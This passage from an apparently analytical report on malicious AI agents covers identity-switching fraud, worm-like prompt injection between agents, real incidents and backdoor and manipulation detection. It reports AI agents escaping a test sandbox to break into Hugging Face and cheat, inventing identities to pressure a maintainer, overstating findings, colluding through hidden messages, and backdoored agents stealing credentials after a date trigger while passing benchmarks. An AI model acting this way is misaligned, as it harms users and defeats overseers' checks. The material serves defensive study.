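Networks often deter cheating by publishing each participant's record, but a cheater can escape a bad record by changing names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out she had made it up and chased her away, she turned up in other groups with new stories.

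Friedman and Resnick studied the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which strangers meet at random. Both players get 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the past behaviour of every name, and in each round newcomers replace some of the players. If players cannot change names, the threat of punishment in the next round is enough to keep everyone cooperating. If they can change names freely, a player can defect and re-register under a new name every round, which earns 2 points per round instead of 1 as long as the others cooperate with newcomers.

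The community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Suppose newcomers have to cooperate in their first round while established players defect against them. A player who defects and then takes a new name gains 1 extra point now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round. Doing so benefits only players who are more likely than not to leave before that round.

These dues also apply to honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better than this once the community contains a few malicious players or its members make occasional mistakes. In theory, an agreement that everyone will defect forever after a single defection would keep all players honest without mistreating newcomers, but one malicious player or one mistake would then ruin the whole community. Entry fees would let members trust newcomers but would exclude people who can't afford them.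 On a network of AI agents, an honest new bookkeeping agent might have to work for very little until it had a record, because customers could not distinguish it from a swindler that had just changed names.

### When a theft is worth losing a name

An agent with a good name has something to lose, so the question is whether a particular theft is worth more. Cheating pays when

G > C + (V_old − V_new).

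G is the one-off gain beyond the honest pay for the job. C is the cost of a new identity. V_old is the value of future business under the old name, and V_new is the value of future business under a new one.

Suppose the old name is worth $500, a new one is worth $420 and registration costs $20. The swindler loses $80 of future business and pays $20 to register, so any theft above $100 is profitable. Knowing only that the old name is worth $500 doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust the agent. If customers were slower to trust newcomers, so that a new name was worth only $100, a theft would have to bring in more than $420 to be profitable.

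Running many agents lowers this threshold because the swindler's other agents can write good reviews for the new name. If those reviews raise its value from $420 to $470, any theft above $50 is profitable.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) develops a fuller version of this condition for markets in which AI agents can change identities. It describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. F is the agent's average rating, and M measures how much evidence supports it, so a perfect score from three customers counts for less than the same score from three thousand. Together, F and M determine v(F, M), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. In each round, an honest agent earns a share f of this business as its fee and decides how much to spend on quality. A dishonest agent takes a larger share, θ (theta), then pays a cost κ (kappa)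 and continues with a damaged reputation or a new name.

The model also allows for deposits. Without them, cheating pays when

(θ − f) × v(F, M) + c > κ + β × (V_honest − V_cheat).

Here c is the money an honest agent would have spent on quality this round. V_honest and V_cheat are the values of the agent's position in the next round after honest work and after cheating. The discount factor β (beta) is less than 1, so later income counts for less. As in the simpler condition, the left side is the immediate gain and the right side is the cost of starting again plus the future business lost.

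Gatta and colleagues assume that better work earns better ratings and that an agent gets no business without both a good rating and some evidence behind it. A better rating or more evidence brings more business, but with diminishing returns. They also assume that nothing happens by chance and that an agent that cheats always ends up with either a damaged name or a new one.

Under these assumptions, a better reputation always makes an agent more valuable to its owner, but it can also make theft more tempting, because customers entrust more money to an agent they trust. If reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation grows with reputation when

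θ > f / (1 − β).

In most of the numerical examples, a thief takes 70% of one round's business, while an honest agent earns a 6% fee each round. If the discount factor β is 0.9, the discounted fees from this round and all later ones add up to 60% of one round's business. This is less than the thief takes, so the best-rated agents have the most reason to cheat. If β is 0.95, the fees add up to 120%, and a better reputation gives an agent more reason to be honest. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so a seller who gets a few large jobs a year is a greater risk than one with steady small orders.

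Gatta and colleagues also compared two consequences of cheating. In one, the agent keeps its name and long record but gets a bad rating. In the other, it has to start again under a new name, which in the examples attracts only 1% as much business as the best possible reputation. Having to start again generally deterred more cheating because the agent lost more of what it had built up. But the model imposes one of these consequences, while a real swindler could choose whichever would hurt it less.

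Both formulas are theoretical. Gatta and colleagues solved their model numerically but did not test it on market data, so the 70% and 6% are assumptions. The formulas also cover only one name at a time. An attacker with fifty names could have several good ones ready before giving up the first, which would make the loss smaller than the model predicts.

### Wider spread

An attacker can also use agents that belong to others. If a hijacked agent passes the attack on, each victim becomes another attacker. Suppose each hijacked agent contacts k others while it remains hijacked, and each contact succeeds with probability p. One agent then hijacks k × p others on average, and each of those does the same. The attack grows as long as

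k × p > 1.

If each agent has five contacts, defenders have to push p below 0.2 to make the attack die out. If p is 0.4, the number of new victims doubles at every step and exceeds a thousand at the tenth. If p is 0.1, the number halves at every step, and the attack reaches an average of one victim beyond the first agent before it dies out.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) measured this kind of spread in simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one hijacked agent, the attack reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of ten and 6.3 turns in a town of twenty. The percentages given for 30, 40 and 50 agents imply about 7, 10 and 11 turns. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of hijacked agents can at most double, so even a perfect attack would need four turns to reach ten agents, slightly fewer than the 4.7 measured.

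This speed depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. When the attack did not also manipulate this rating, the agents stopped recalling the attack, and it died out after about three turns. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so these figures illustrate how an attack can spread but don't establish how fast it would spread today.

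A larger test used OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first titled *ClawWorm*, reports 2,250 trials on an isolated network. The trials covered every combination of five models, three ways of delivering the attack and three kinds of harmful task, with 50 trials for each. A trial counted as a success only if the victim stored the attacker's instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the instructions on in a new conversation. The attacking agent could try up to three times. Of all the trials, 63% succeeded.

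| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | New victims per agent if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

By this measure, the attack would grow with any of these models. With only one attempt per victim, however, Kimi's figure would fall to 1.1, barely enough for growth. The five contacts are an assumption, not a measurement. From the same assumption, Zhang and colleagues projected that the attack would reach nearly all of a population of 40,000 agents unless owners repaired their agents quickly. The longest chains in the experiment had five steps.

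The success rates also understate how readily the attack spreads, because an agent can pass on the instructions without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi carried out the task in 48% of trials but passed on the instructions in 55%. A defence that blocks only the harmful task could therefore leave the spread almost unchanged.

The attack's route also affected how far it spread. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues let the attack pass from agent to agent for up to five steps. The chains averaged 4.8 steps when the agents shared it through an add-on in a public marketplace, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the message itself, because the wording became vaguer and less commanding with each copy.

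Owners can greatly lower p. OpenClaw has an optional setting that confines an agent's tools to a temporary workspace, so changes to its permanent instructions disappear when the session ends. With this setting on, the attack failed in every trial. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the setting on, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical users.

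### What the simple condition leaves out

k depends on how long an agent stays hijacked. Suppose a hijacked agent contacts five new agents a day and its owner takes 20 days to notice. Then k is 100, and the attack grows if p is above 0.01. If the owner checked daily, k would be only five. An attack that rarely succeeds in a single conversation can therefore still spread if hijacked agents go unnoticed for long enough.

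Some agents also have far more contacts than others. Most may deal with two or three, while an agent that runs a directory or hands out jobs deals with thousands. An attack that would die out among ordinary agents can spread widely once it reaches a busy one. But an agent that keeps contacting the same few partners soon runs out of new victims, as does any attack that has already reached most of the network.

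The condition treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. But agents that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a message that works on one may work on most of them. Shared software also means that one update can protect all its users at once. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory because other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

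### Agents that each look harmless

An attacker can also give each agent a different part of a job, whereas fake voters all do the same thing. In Lee and Tiwari's tests of data theft, the attacker had to hijack three agents: one that could read outside documents, one with access to the customer records, and one that could write and run programs that sent data elsewhere. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, a version of the attack that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, so it was poorly suited to theft.

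Those agents belonged to a single application, but someone who builds malicious agents can assign their roles in advance. Suppose the swindler sells the importer three services under different names. His currency converter receives the amounts she owes and their due dates, and his address checker receives her suppliers' details. Neither requests more than its job requires. His billing agent can then send her a false invoice with the right supplier, amount and date. If she discovers the fraud, the invoice won't show her where those details came from.

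Agents collude when they appear independent but secretly act together at somebody else's expense. Separate swindlers struggle to do this because any of them could keep the money or betray the others. An attacker who owns all the agents avoids this problem and can let one lose money so that another makes more. Schroeder de Witt lists secret collusion and coordinated attacks whose parts look harmless among the main dangers of open networks, citing other researchers' work on each. Colluding agents may hide their messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

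Dividing the work among agents gives an attacker more chances to fail, as when Chugh and colleagues' agents garbled the professor's schedule. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments with groups of more than three agents that could all see the whole conversation, an attack that did not copy itself stole data about 8% more often on average than one that did. This was probably because copying the attack gave each agent one more task to get wrong.

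## Have such agents appeared outside the laboratory?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, against victims they had set up themselves. Since 2025, security companies and governments have also reported agents that attacked real organisations. These reports cover very different things, from a burglar who gets help with typing commands to software that works alone for days. Five questions help to compare them:

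- Who intended the harm?
- Did somebody build the agent for it?
- Was the victim another agent?
- What did the victim lose?
- How good is the evidence?

People have used agents to steal, and some of the losses are large, but most of the known victims are companies and their servers. None of the cases below matches the importer's case, in which a malicious agent joins an open network, deceives another agent and demonstrably takes something from it.

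### The Skynet agent

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected system to attract attackers. This one posed as an AI service that anyone on the internet could use. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how the operators of an attacking agent, whose autonomous mode they called "Skynet", sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a real language model to carry it out.

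The prompt instructed the agent to look for more exposed AI services, steal databases and login details, and install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' computers. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included text meant to keep the model from refusing. The operators meant to run the agent on other people's models instead of supplying one, so that a stranger would pay for the computing and no provider could close the operators' account.

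The malicious intent is clear, since the operators plainly built the agent to steal from servers across the internet, which nobody could have authorized. The agent looked for models it could use and servers it could steal from. It did not look for other agents to trade with or deceive, although some of its targets were MCP servers, which connect models to tools.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether Skynet ever had a victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* says that the honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools. A day after the prompt, a different address sent the honeypot a script for installing a cryptocurrency miner, which it also did not run. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent stole credentials and installed miners, but Symantec captured only instructions to do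 so. The same article says that Symantec gives no number of victims or attackers.

The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. These came from everyone who probed it, mostly people or programs looking for exposed AI services or trying stolen keys, so the total does not measure Skynet's reach.

### Agents in real break-ins

Anthropic reported an earlier case in November 2025. A group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed it worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details.

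A group of spies made Claude Code agents malicious through the instructions it gave them, although Anthropic had not built Claude Code for spying. Anthropic could examine how the group had used its service, so it was better placed than most to report what happened. It did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot check what they lost.

There is more evidence of loss from ARTEX, open-source software that turns a goal written in plain language into commands and has agents carry them out. Its developer released it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various attackers have used it against organisations around the world since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The developer withdrew the software on 8 October,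 but copies and a commercial version remain available.

ARTEX works with whichever language model its operator connects. The attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this choice to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a request looks like a security test. A provider that refuses such requests therefore protects victims only if attackers cannot switch to another.

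Attackers using ARTEX took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* also reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. Nothing in the accounts suggests that ARTEX harmed these people and companies by deceiving another party's agent.

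The figures for other ARTEX attacks differ because sources count different things. In October, attackers used a backup service to reach its customers' systems. The FBI writes that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of them, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempts to sign in to that many. iAfrica also describes attempts, and adds that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers whose systems the attackers had entered, about 7% of the larger number.

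iAfrica, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that a Chinese espionage group known as Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike, but reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. One organisation can own many targets, which might explain the gap, but neither article gives this explanation. Nine organisations is the safer figure until someone reconciles the two.

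### Stolen AI access

Other agents have also made strangers pay for their models, as Skynet planned to do. Amazon's decoy servers attracted agents that stole the keys that programs use to log in to AI services. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found that the stolen keys paid for the models that searched for more keys. An attacker can expand such an operation without spending much money, and closing one stolen account will not stop it.

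The agents accidentally sent Amazon's decoys some of their own records, including their instructions and reported findings. But an agent's report that it stole something does not prove it did, as GTG-1002's invented login details show. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records and had only moderate confidence that the attackers used ARTEX.

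Victims' bills are better evidence of loss. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, investigated several thefts of AI access in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day in some cases, and a total of $1 million in the worst. The losses are well established, but it is unclear what part malicious agents played. In one case, a network of infected computers used leaked login details to make millions of requests in about 24 hours, which an ordinary program could do.

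### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, is much closer to an open network. Agents whose owners don't know each other exchange advice, software and instructions there. Agents must pass a test before posting, but people can get around it and post through an agent's account. Some of the "agents" in any study of Moltbook are therefore people or simple scripts.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts wrote between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model first sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then assigned each harmful post to one of three classes. A post that fitted several classes went into the most serious one.

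| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harassment, insults and hatred | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Pressure, false authority, appeals to fear, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of login details, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful but unclassified | | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful posts | | 41,793 | 18.28% |

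Most of the 18.28% total comes from the manipulative class, which is the least reliable. The researchers checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model's labels most often in this class. They warn that it may include too much, because the model classified posts by their wording, without information about what the posters intended. Agents on Moltbook often write manifestos about their freedom, and a model could easily misclassify one as an attempt to control its readers. 10a Labs gives no error rate. If half of the manipulative posts were harmless, the total would fall to about 12%.

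The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious. This review could remove false alarms but could not find malicious posts that the model had missed. The malicious category also covers more than theft. One of its largest groups was about 180 posts from two accounts, which falsely predicted that civilisation would collapse.

A few accounts can distort such percentages. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 harmful posts, 4,999 of them within one minute. If the model classed all of them as harmful, removing them would lower the total from 18.3% to 15.6%. Of these posts, 1,884 contained a prompt injection that imitated a system message and tried to get other agents to vote for or follow an account. Other researchers also traced most of the prompt injections they observed on Moltbook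 to one actor. Many attacks on an open network may therefore come from very few attackers.

The number of agents is also a misleading sign of independence. Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered agents in February 2026, but Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per owner. Many of these agents may never have posted.

Readers usually cannot tell from a post whether a malicious agent, a hijacked agent or a person wrote it, but the intended victims were clearly other agents. The writers urged them to install unknown software, reveal their keys or route their language-model requests through a stranger's server, which could then read everything. 10a Labs measured how many such posts agents might see, but not how many agents obeyed them. In laboratory tests, where researchers can watch the victim, the share of agents that complied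 ranged from almost none to all, so the number of posts is a poor guide to the damage.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

OpenClaw agents could install add-ons from ClawHub, a public marketplace. ThreatCluster's *ClawSwarm Campaign Co-opts AI Agents for Crypto Mining* summarises an investigation by the company Manifold Security into thirty add-ons from a single user. The add-ons looked like ordinary tools, such as ones for scheduling tasks or improving security, but hidden instructions made an agent register with an outside server and create a cryptocurrency wallet without its owner's consent.

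This case is closer to the subject of this report than Skynet is. The publisher used false descriptions to manipulate other people's agents and appropriate their work. But the publisher needed only text files in a marketplace to do this, without a malicious agent. The agents that installed the add-ons were hijacked, and their owners paid for the computing.

The add-ons had about 9,800 downloads, which is only a rough upper limit on the number of victims. One person may have downloaded several add-ons, and some downloads may have come from automated scanners or from people who never used the software. If everyone had downloaded all thirty, the total would represent only about 330 people. The download count also does not show how many agents followed the hidden instructions or whether the publisher earned money.

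### Harm that nobody ordered

An agent can attack a real company without anyone intending it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual safety filters and made the models less likely to refuse, to measure their full ability. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an agent escaped the restricted test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, apparently to find the solutions to the test.

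Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent had also stored material in two public repositories, and investigators recovered 510 of the 544 items, including files taken during the attack. The evidence for this intrusion is much stronger than for Skynet, where Symantec had the plan but no sign of what followed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a much larger group of attackers in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face both called the intrusion an attempt to cheat on the test. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. By either account, no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

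The agents were misaligned rather than malicious. OpenAI had asked them to attack software, but only inside the test, and it is responsible for the conditions under which they escaped. The case also matters for malicious agents because hundreds of these agents cooperated without a person assigning their roles, which suggests that an attacker who owns many agents might not have to plan their cooperation.

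The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported runs in August 2026 in which agents invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts. This would look to the maintainer much like a swindler's Sybil attack.

### Better tools or autonomous attackers?

Sceptics can argue that most of these cases involve people using new tools, or ordinary malware that targets AI systems. NadMesh, a network of infected computers that appeared in July 2026, fits the second description. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that it searched for AI services and collected keys from them. But more than half of the attack traffic researchers observed was aimed at two common kinds of software for running and building programs, while attacks through MCP made up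 0.78%. The operator claimed 3,811 stolen keys on a display whose other figures contradicted one another.

Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a break-in to the retailer's web server in September 2026. The attackers first worked by hand, making typing errors, and security software stopped every program they tried to install. The next day they returned with long, faultless scripts, some with comments that read like a language model's reasoning, and within minutes they were collecting login details. People still directed the attack, but AI made them more effective. Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September.

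The techniques are mostly old as well. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and all fitted an existing category. However, Anthropic's *attack navigator* points out that the catalogue has no entry for an agent that directs an attack and changes its plan along the way. The match therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the catalogue records how somebody broke in, not whether a person or a model decided what to do next.

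Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provides some evidence that autonomous attackers have arrived. Its subtitle states that agentic threat activity "crosses a significant threshold". Google's analysts found a server on which a group of agents studied newly published software fixes, worked out the flaws behind them and launched attacks. Help Net Security quotes the analysts as seeing this happen "without a human in the loop for the first time". The server also held data stolen from victims. However, a note in its settings described the system as a pilot, and Google added that the mechanics of such break-ins remain the same.

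Another claim of full autonomy rests on weaker evidence. Willing (2026) reports in *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* that the security company Sysdig found no evidence of direct human intervention during a ransomware attack carried out by AI agents. However, a person who instructed the agents from elsewhere might leave no trace on the victim's computers. Sysdig also sells protection against such attacks, as do several of the companies behind the other reports.

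Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "autonomous". Autonomous attackers have appeared outside the laboratory if the word means that no person approves each step, and Google's case is the best evidence. But if it means that no person chose the goal, none of the agents built or instructed to steal was autonomous. A person wrote Skynet's instructions, and ARTEX gets its targets from a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest to choosing a harmful goal themselves, and nobody had meant them to cause harm outside the test.

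The sceptics are therefore right that people are still behind the thefts and that the methods are familiar, but agents have gone from a curiosity to a regular part of real attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) reports 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, of which only eight might have come from AI agents. Two years later, the FBI was warning about agents that people with minimal technical skill could use against several organisations at once. These sources counted different things, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

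The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers, because more careful ones would be less likely to appear in these reports. Skynet's operators sent their instructions to a decoy, and the group Google discovered left its server open. Google's analysts also think current attack software gives up stealth for speed.

This matters even more for fraud between agents. Honeypots imitate unprotected servers, so they attract agents that break into systems rather than agents that cheat their customers. An importer who pays $40 for a poor audit will probably complain to the seller or forget about it, and no security company will investigate. The lack of a proven case like hers is therefore only weak evidence that such fraud is rare.

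| Case | Who intended the harm? | Built for it? | Was the victim another agent? | Proven loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Its operators | Yes | No, mainly exposed models and servers | None | Captured instructions, no observed results |
| GTG-1002 | Spies, according to Anthropic | No, a general coding agent | No | A few break-ins, extent unknown | The provider's own investigation |
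| ARTEX attacks | Criminals and spies | No, according to its developer | No | Data on about 67,000 people in one campaign | FBI alert and security companies |
| Moltbook posts | Some of the posters | Usually unknown | Yes, as the intended target | None | Posts counted by a language model, partly checked by hand |
| ClawHub add-ons | Their publisher | The add-ons were, the agents were not | Yes | Unknown, about 9,800 downloads | One company's investigation |
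| Hugging Face | Nobody outside the test | For attacks inside the test only | No | Internal access and some files | Detailed logs and recovered files |
| AI Security Institute runs | Nobody | No | No, a software maintainer | None established | The institute's own account |

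## Can a malicious agent be recognised?

The importer sees little of the bookkeeper she hires, but other observers can see more. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, a directory can give an agent test jobs before admitting it, and a network can require its members to keep a record of their actions.

| What the observer sees | Who usually sees it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
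| The model's weights | Whoever downloads or hosts the model | Some backdoors | Dishonest instructions given to an ordinary model |
| Answers in a test | A directory or a cautious customer | Cheating under test conditions | Cheating under other conditions |
| The conversation | The other party | Pressure, flattery, attempts to steer | Plausible lies |
| The record of actions | The agent's operator, or an auditor | Harmful commands, and who sent what to whom | Anything the agent does off the record |

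None of these shows intent, since a hijacked agent can leave the same record as a malicious one.

### The model's weights

Scanning a model's weights can reveal a backdoor, but it would not have helped the importer. The swindler ran the agent on his own computers, so she had no weights to scan. Even if she had, he could have used an ordinary model with a dishonest prompt, and a scan would correctly have found nothing wrong with the model.

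Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model to repeat pieces of its training data. Backdoored models tend to have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It picks out phrases that recur in these pieces.
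3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions. A trigger typically makes the model process the phrase almost separately from the question, vary its answers less and depart from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten likeliest phrases on further questions and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

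The scanner needs the model's weights, and the researchers tested it mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases, in models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Its last step also needs a way to measure harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that looks for security holes to measure harm from the insecure code, but a backdoor that copies invoices would need a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model and does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

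In another method, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), a trusted model is trained to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the imitator learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. Both models then process a second set of prompts, in 518 groups of ten, and the method ranks the groups by how much the two models' internal activity differs. A person looks for clues to any hidden behaviour in the groups that differ most.

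One suspect model had learned to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78 for this model, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, while a random order scored 0.18. For a model triggered by a code word, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. If a collection contained nothing close to the trigger, the top of the ranking would offer few clues. The researchers also tested one way for an attacker to hide the backdoor, but it did not work without weakening the backdoor.

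Triggers are harder to find when they are situations rather than phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew which harmful action their models would take and searched for the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A defender may not need to find the trigger, though. Anthropic researchers detected sleeper agents by checking their internal activity for signs that they were about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such detectors can rank a harmful case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time in purpose-built models.

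Most of this work concerns models that answer questions or write code. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) found that defences designed specifically for backdoored agents were still scarce.

### Tests before admission

A directory that tests new agents on sample jobs and admits those that do them honestly could still admit malicious ones. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used two small Qwen3 models to build agents that would pass such a test. The agents did what users asked when the date in their instructions was before 2026. From 2026 on, they did the same work but also uploaded the user's login details to an outside address. The upload occurred in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 or later and at most 0.6% of earlier-dated ones. At the models' normal settings, none of the agents' replies mentioned it.

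Ordinary tests did not expose these agents. Across 18 standard benchmarks, the larger model scored about the same on average as the model it was built from. The smaller one scored about six points lower, but this would not prove it had a backdoor, because fine-tuning alone can lower scores. On a test of truthfulness, the larger model was within 0.3 points of a clean version that the researchers trained on the same material without the poisoned half.

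Tests by a directory in 2025 would have found almost nothing wrong with these agents. Repeating the tests in 2026 would have helped only if they had covered the agents' actions as well as their replies.

Passing a test would prove little even for an agent without a backdoor. An agent that cheats at random on one job in a hundred has a 37% chance of completing a hundred test jobs without cheating. The operator can also replace the prompt or the model after the test, and an outsider can hijack an honest agent later. A dishonest agent may also behave well until its good record brings in jobs worth stealing from. No finite set of tests can rule out harmful behaviour that depends on conditions the tests did not include.

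Raising a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, can help tests reveal a backdoor. At a very high temperature, Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored models attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the clean twin never did in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and a directory would need its own copy of the model to change the temperature. The researchers could also tell the models apart by how far training had moved their weights, but this comparison requires a clean twin. A directory could train one only if it knew how the publisher had trained the suspect model, and the publisher might lie about that.

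The importer could run a simpler test on her own bookkeeper by hiding a few invoices with known double payments among the two hundred. The bookkeeper could not easily tell these from the rest, so it could not behave honestly only on the test invoices. This would expose made-up results, but not a bookkeeper that does the audit properly and keeps the bank details.

### The conversation

Someone who can't inspect an agent's weights or test it can still read what it writes. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, studied whether this is enough to recognise a malicious agent. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play both users and assistants in conversations about eight kinds of decision, such as what to eat for lunch, whether to invest savings in shares and whether to report misconduct at work. About a fifth of the assistants had instructions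 to steer the user towards a choice that contradicted the user's goals.

In the short version, which the paper calls zero-round, the user described a first inclination, the assistant made one recommendation, and the user accepted it, rejected it or asked for more information. In the longer version, the user replied and the assistant revised its recommendation before the user decided. Some of the malicious assistants also planned their strategy before the conversation began. The users accepted the malicious assistants' recommendations at these rates:

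| | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant planned first | 15% | 36% |
| Assistant did not plan | 2% | 6% |

The rise from 15% to 36% therefore shows the effect of one more round when every assistant had planned. Planning had a larger effect, raising acceptance more than sixfold in both versions. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user openly, and users often noticed. Those with a plan would first agree with the user, then dwell on the risks, and only later suggest the alternative.

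To detect the malicious assistants, Pi and colleagues had a language model summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve, then judge whether the conversation was manipulative. In one version it answered yes or no. In the other it gave a score from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 2 for raising an alarm. Adding up the results for all eight kinds of decision gives:

| Detector | Malicious conversations caught | Malicious conversations missed | Honest conversations wrongly flagged |
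|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 395 of 1,472 (27%) | 1,077 (73%) | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) |
| Score | 1,177 of 1,472 (80%) | 295 (20%) | 129 of 6,520 (2.0%) |

Pi and colleagues write in their abstract that the detector had zero false positives, but their counts show 15 even for the more cautious version. The score caught three times as many manipulators but raised more false alarms, nearly half of them in conversations about reporting misconduct. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same conversations, so it may do worse on new ones.

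The yes-or-no detector caught 52% of the manipulators in financial conversations but no more than a third in any other kind. False investment claims and pressure to act may be easier to spot than bad advice about a friendship. Assistants that planned persuaded users most often, and they were also harder to detect because they received lower manipulation scores. These rates come from conversations with simulated users, and they may no longer hold because newer models may be better at both manipulating and noticing manipulation.

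A detector of this kind checks the wording for signs of manipulation, but some lies contain no such signs. In Chugh and colleagues' tests, the false message that worked every time on GPT-5.4 was a routine statement that an appointment had been cancelled. The invoice fraud would look just as routine.

### The record of actions

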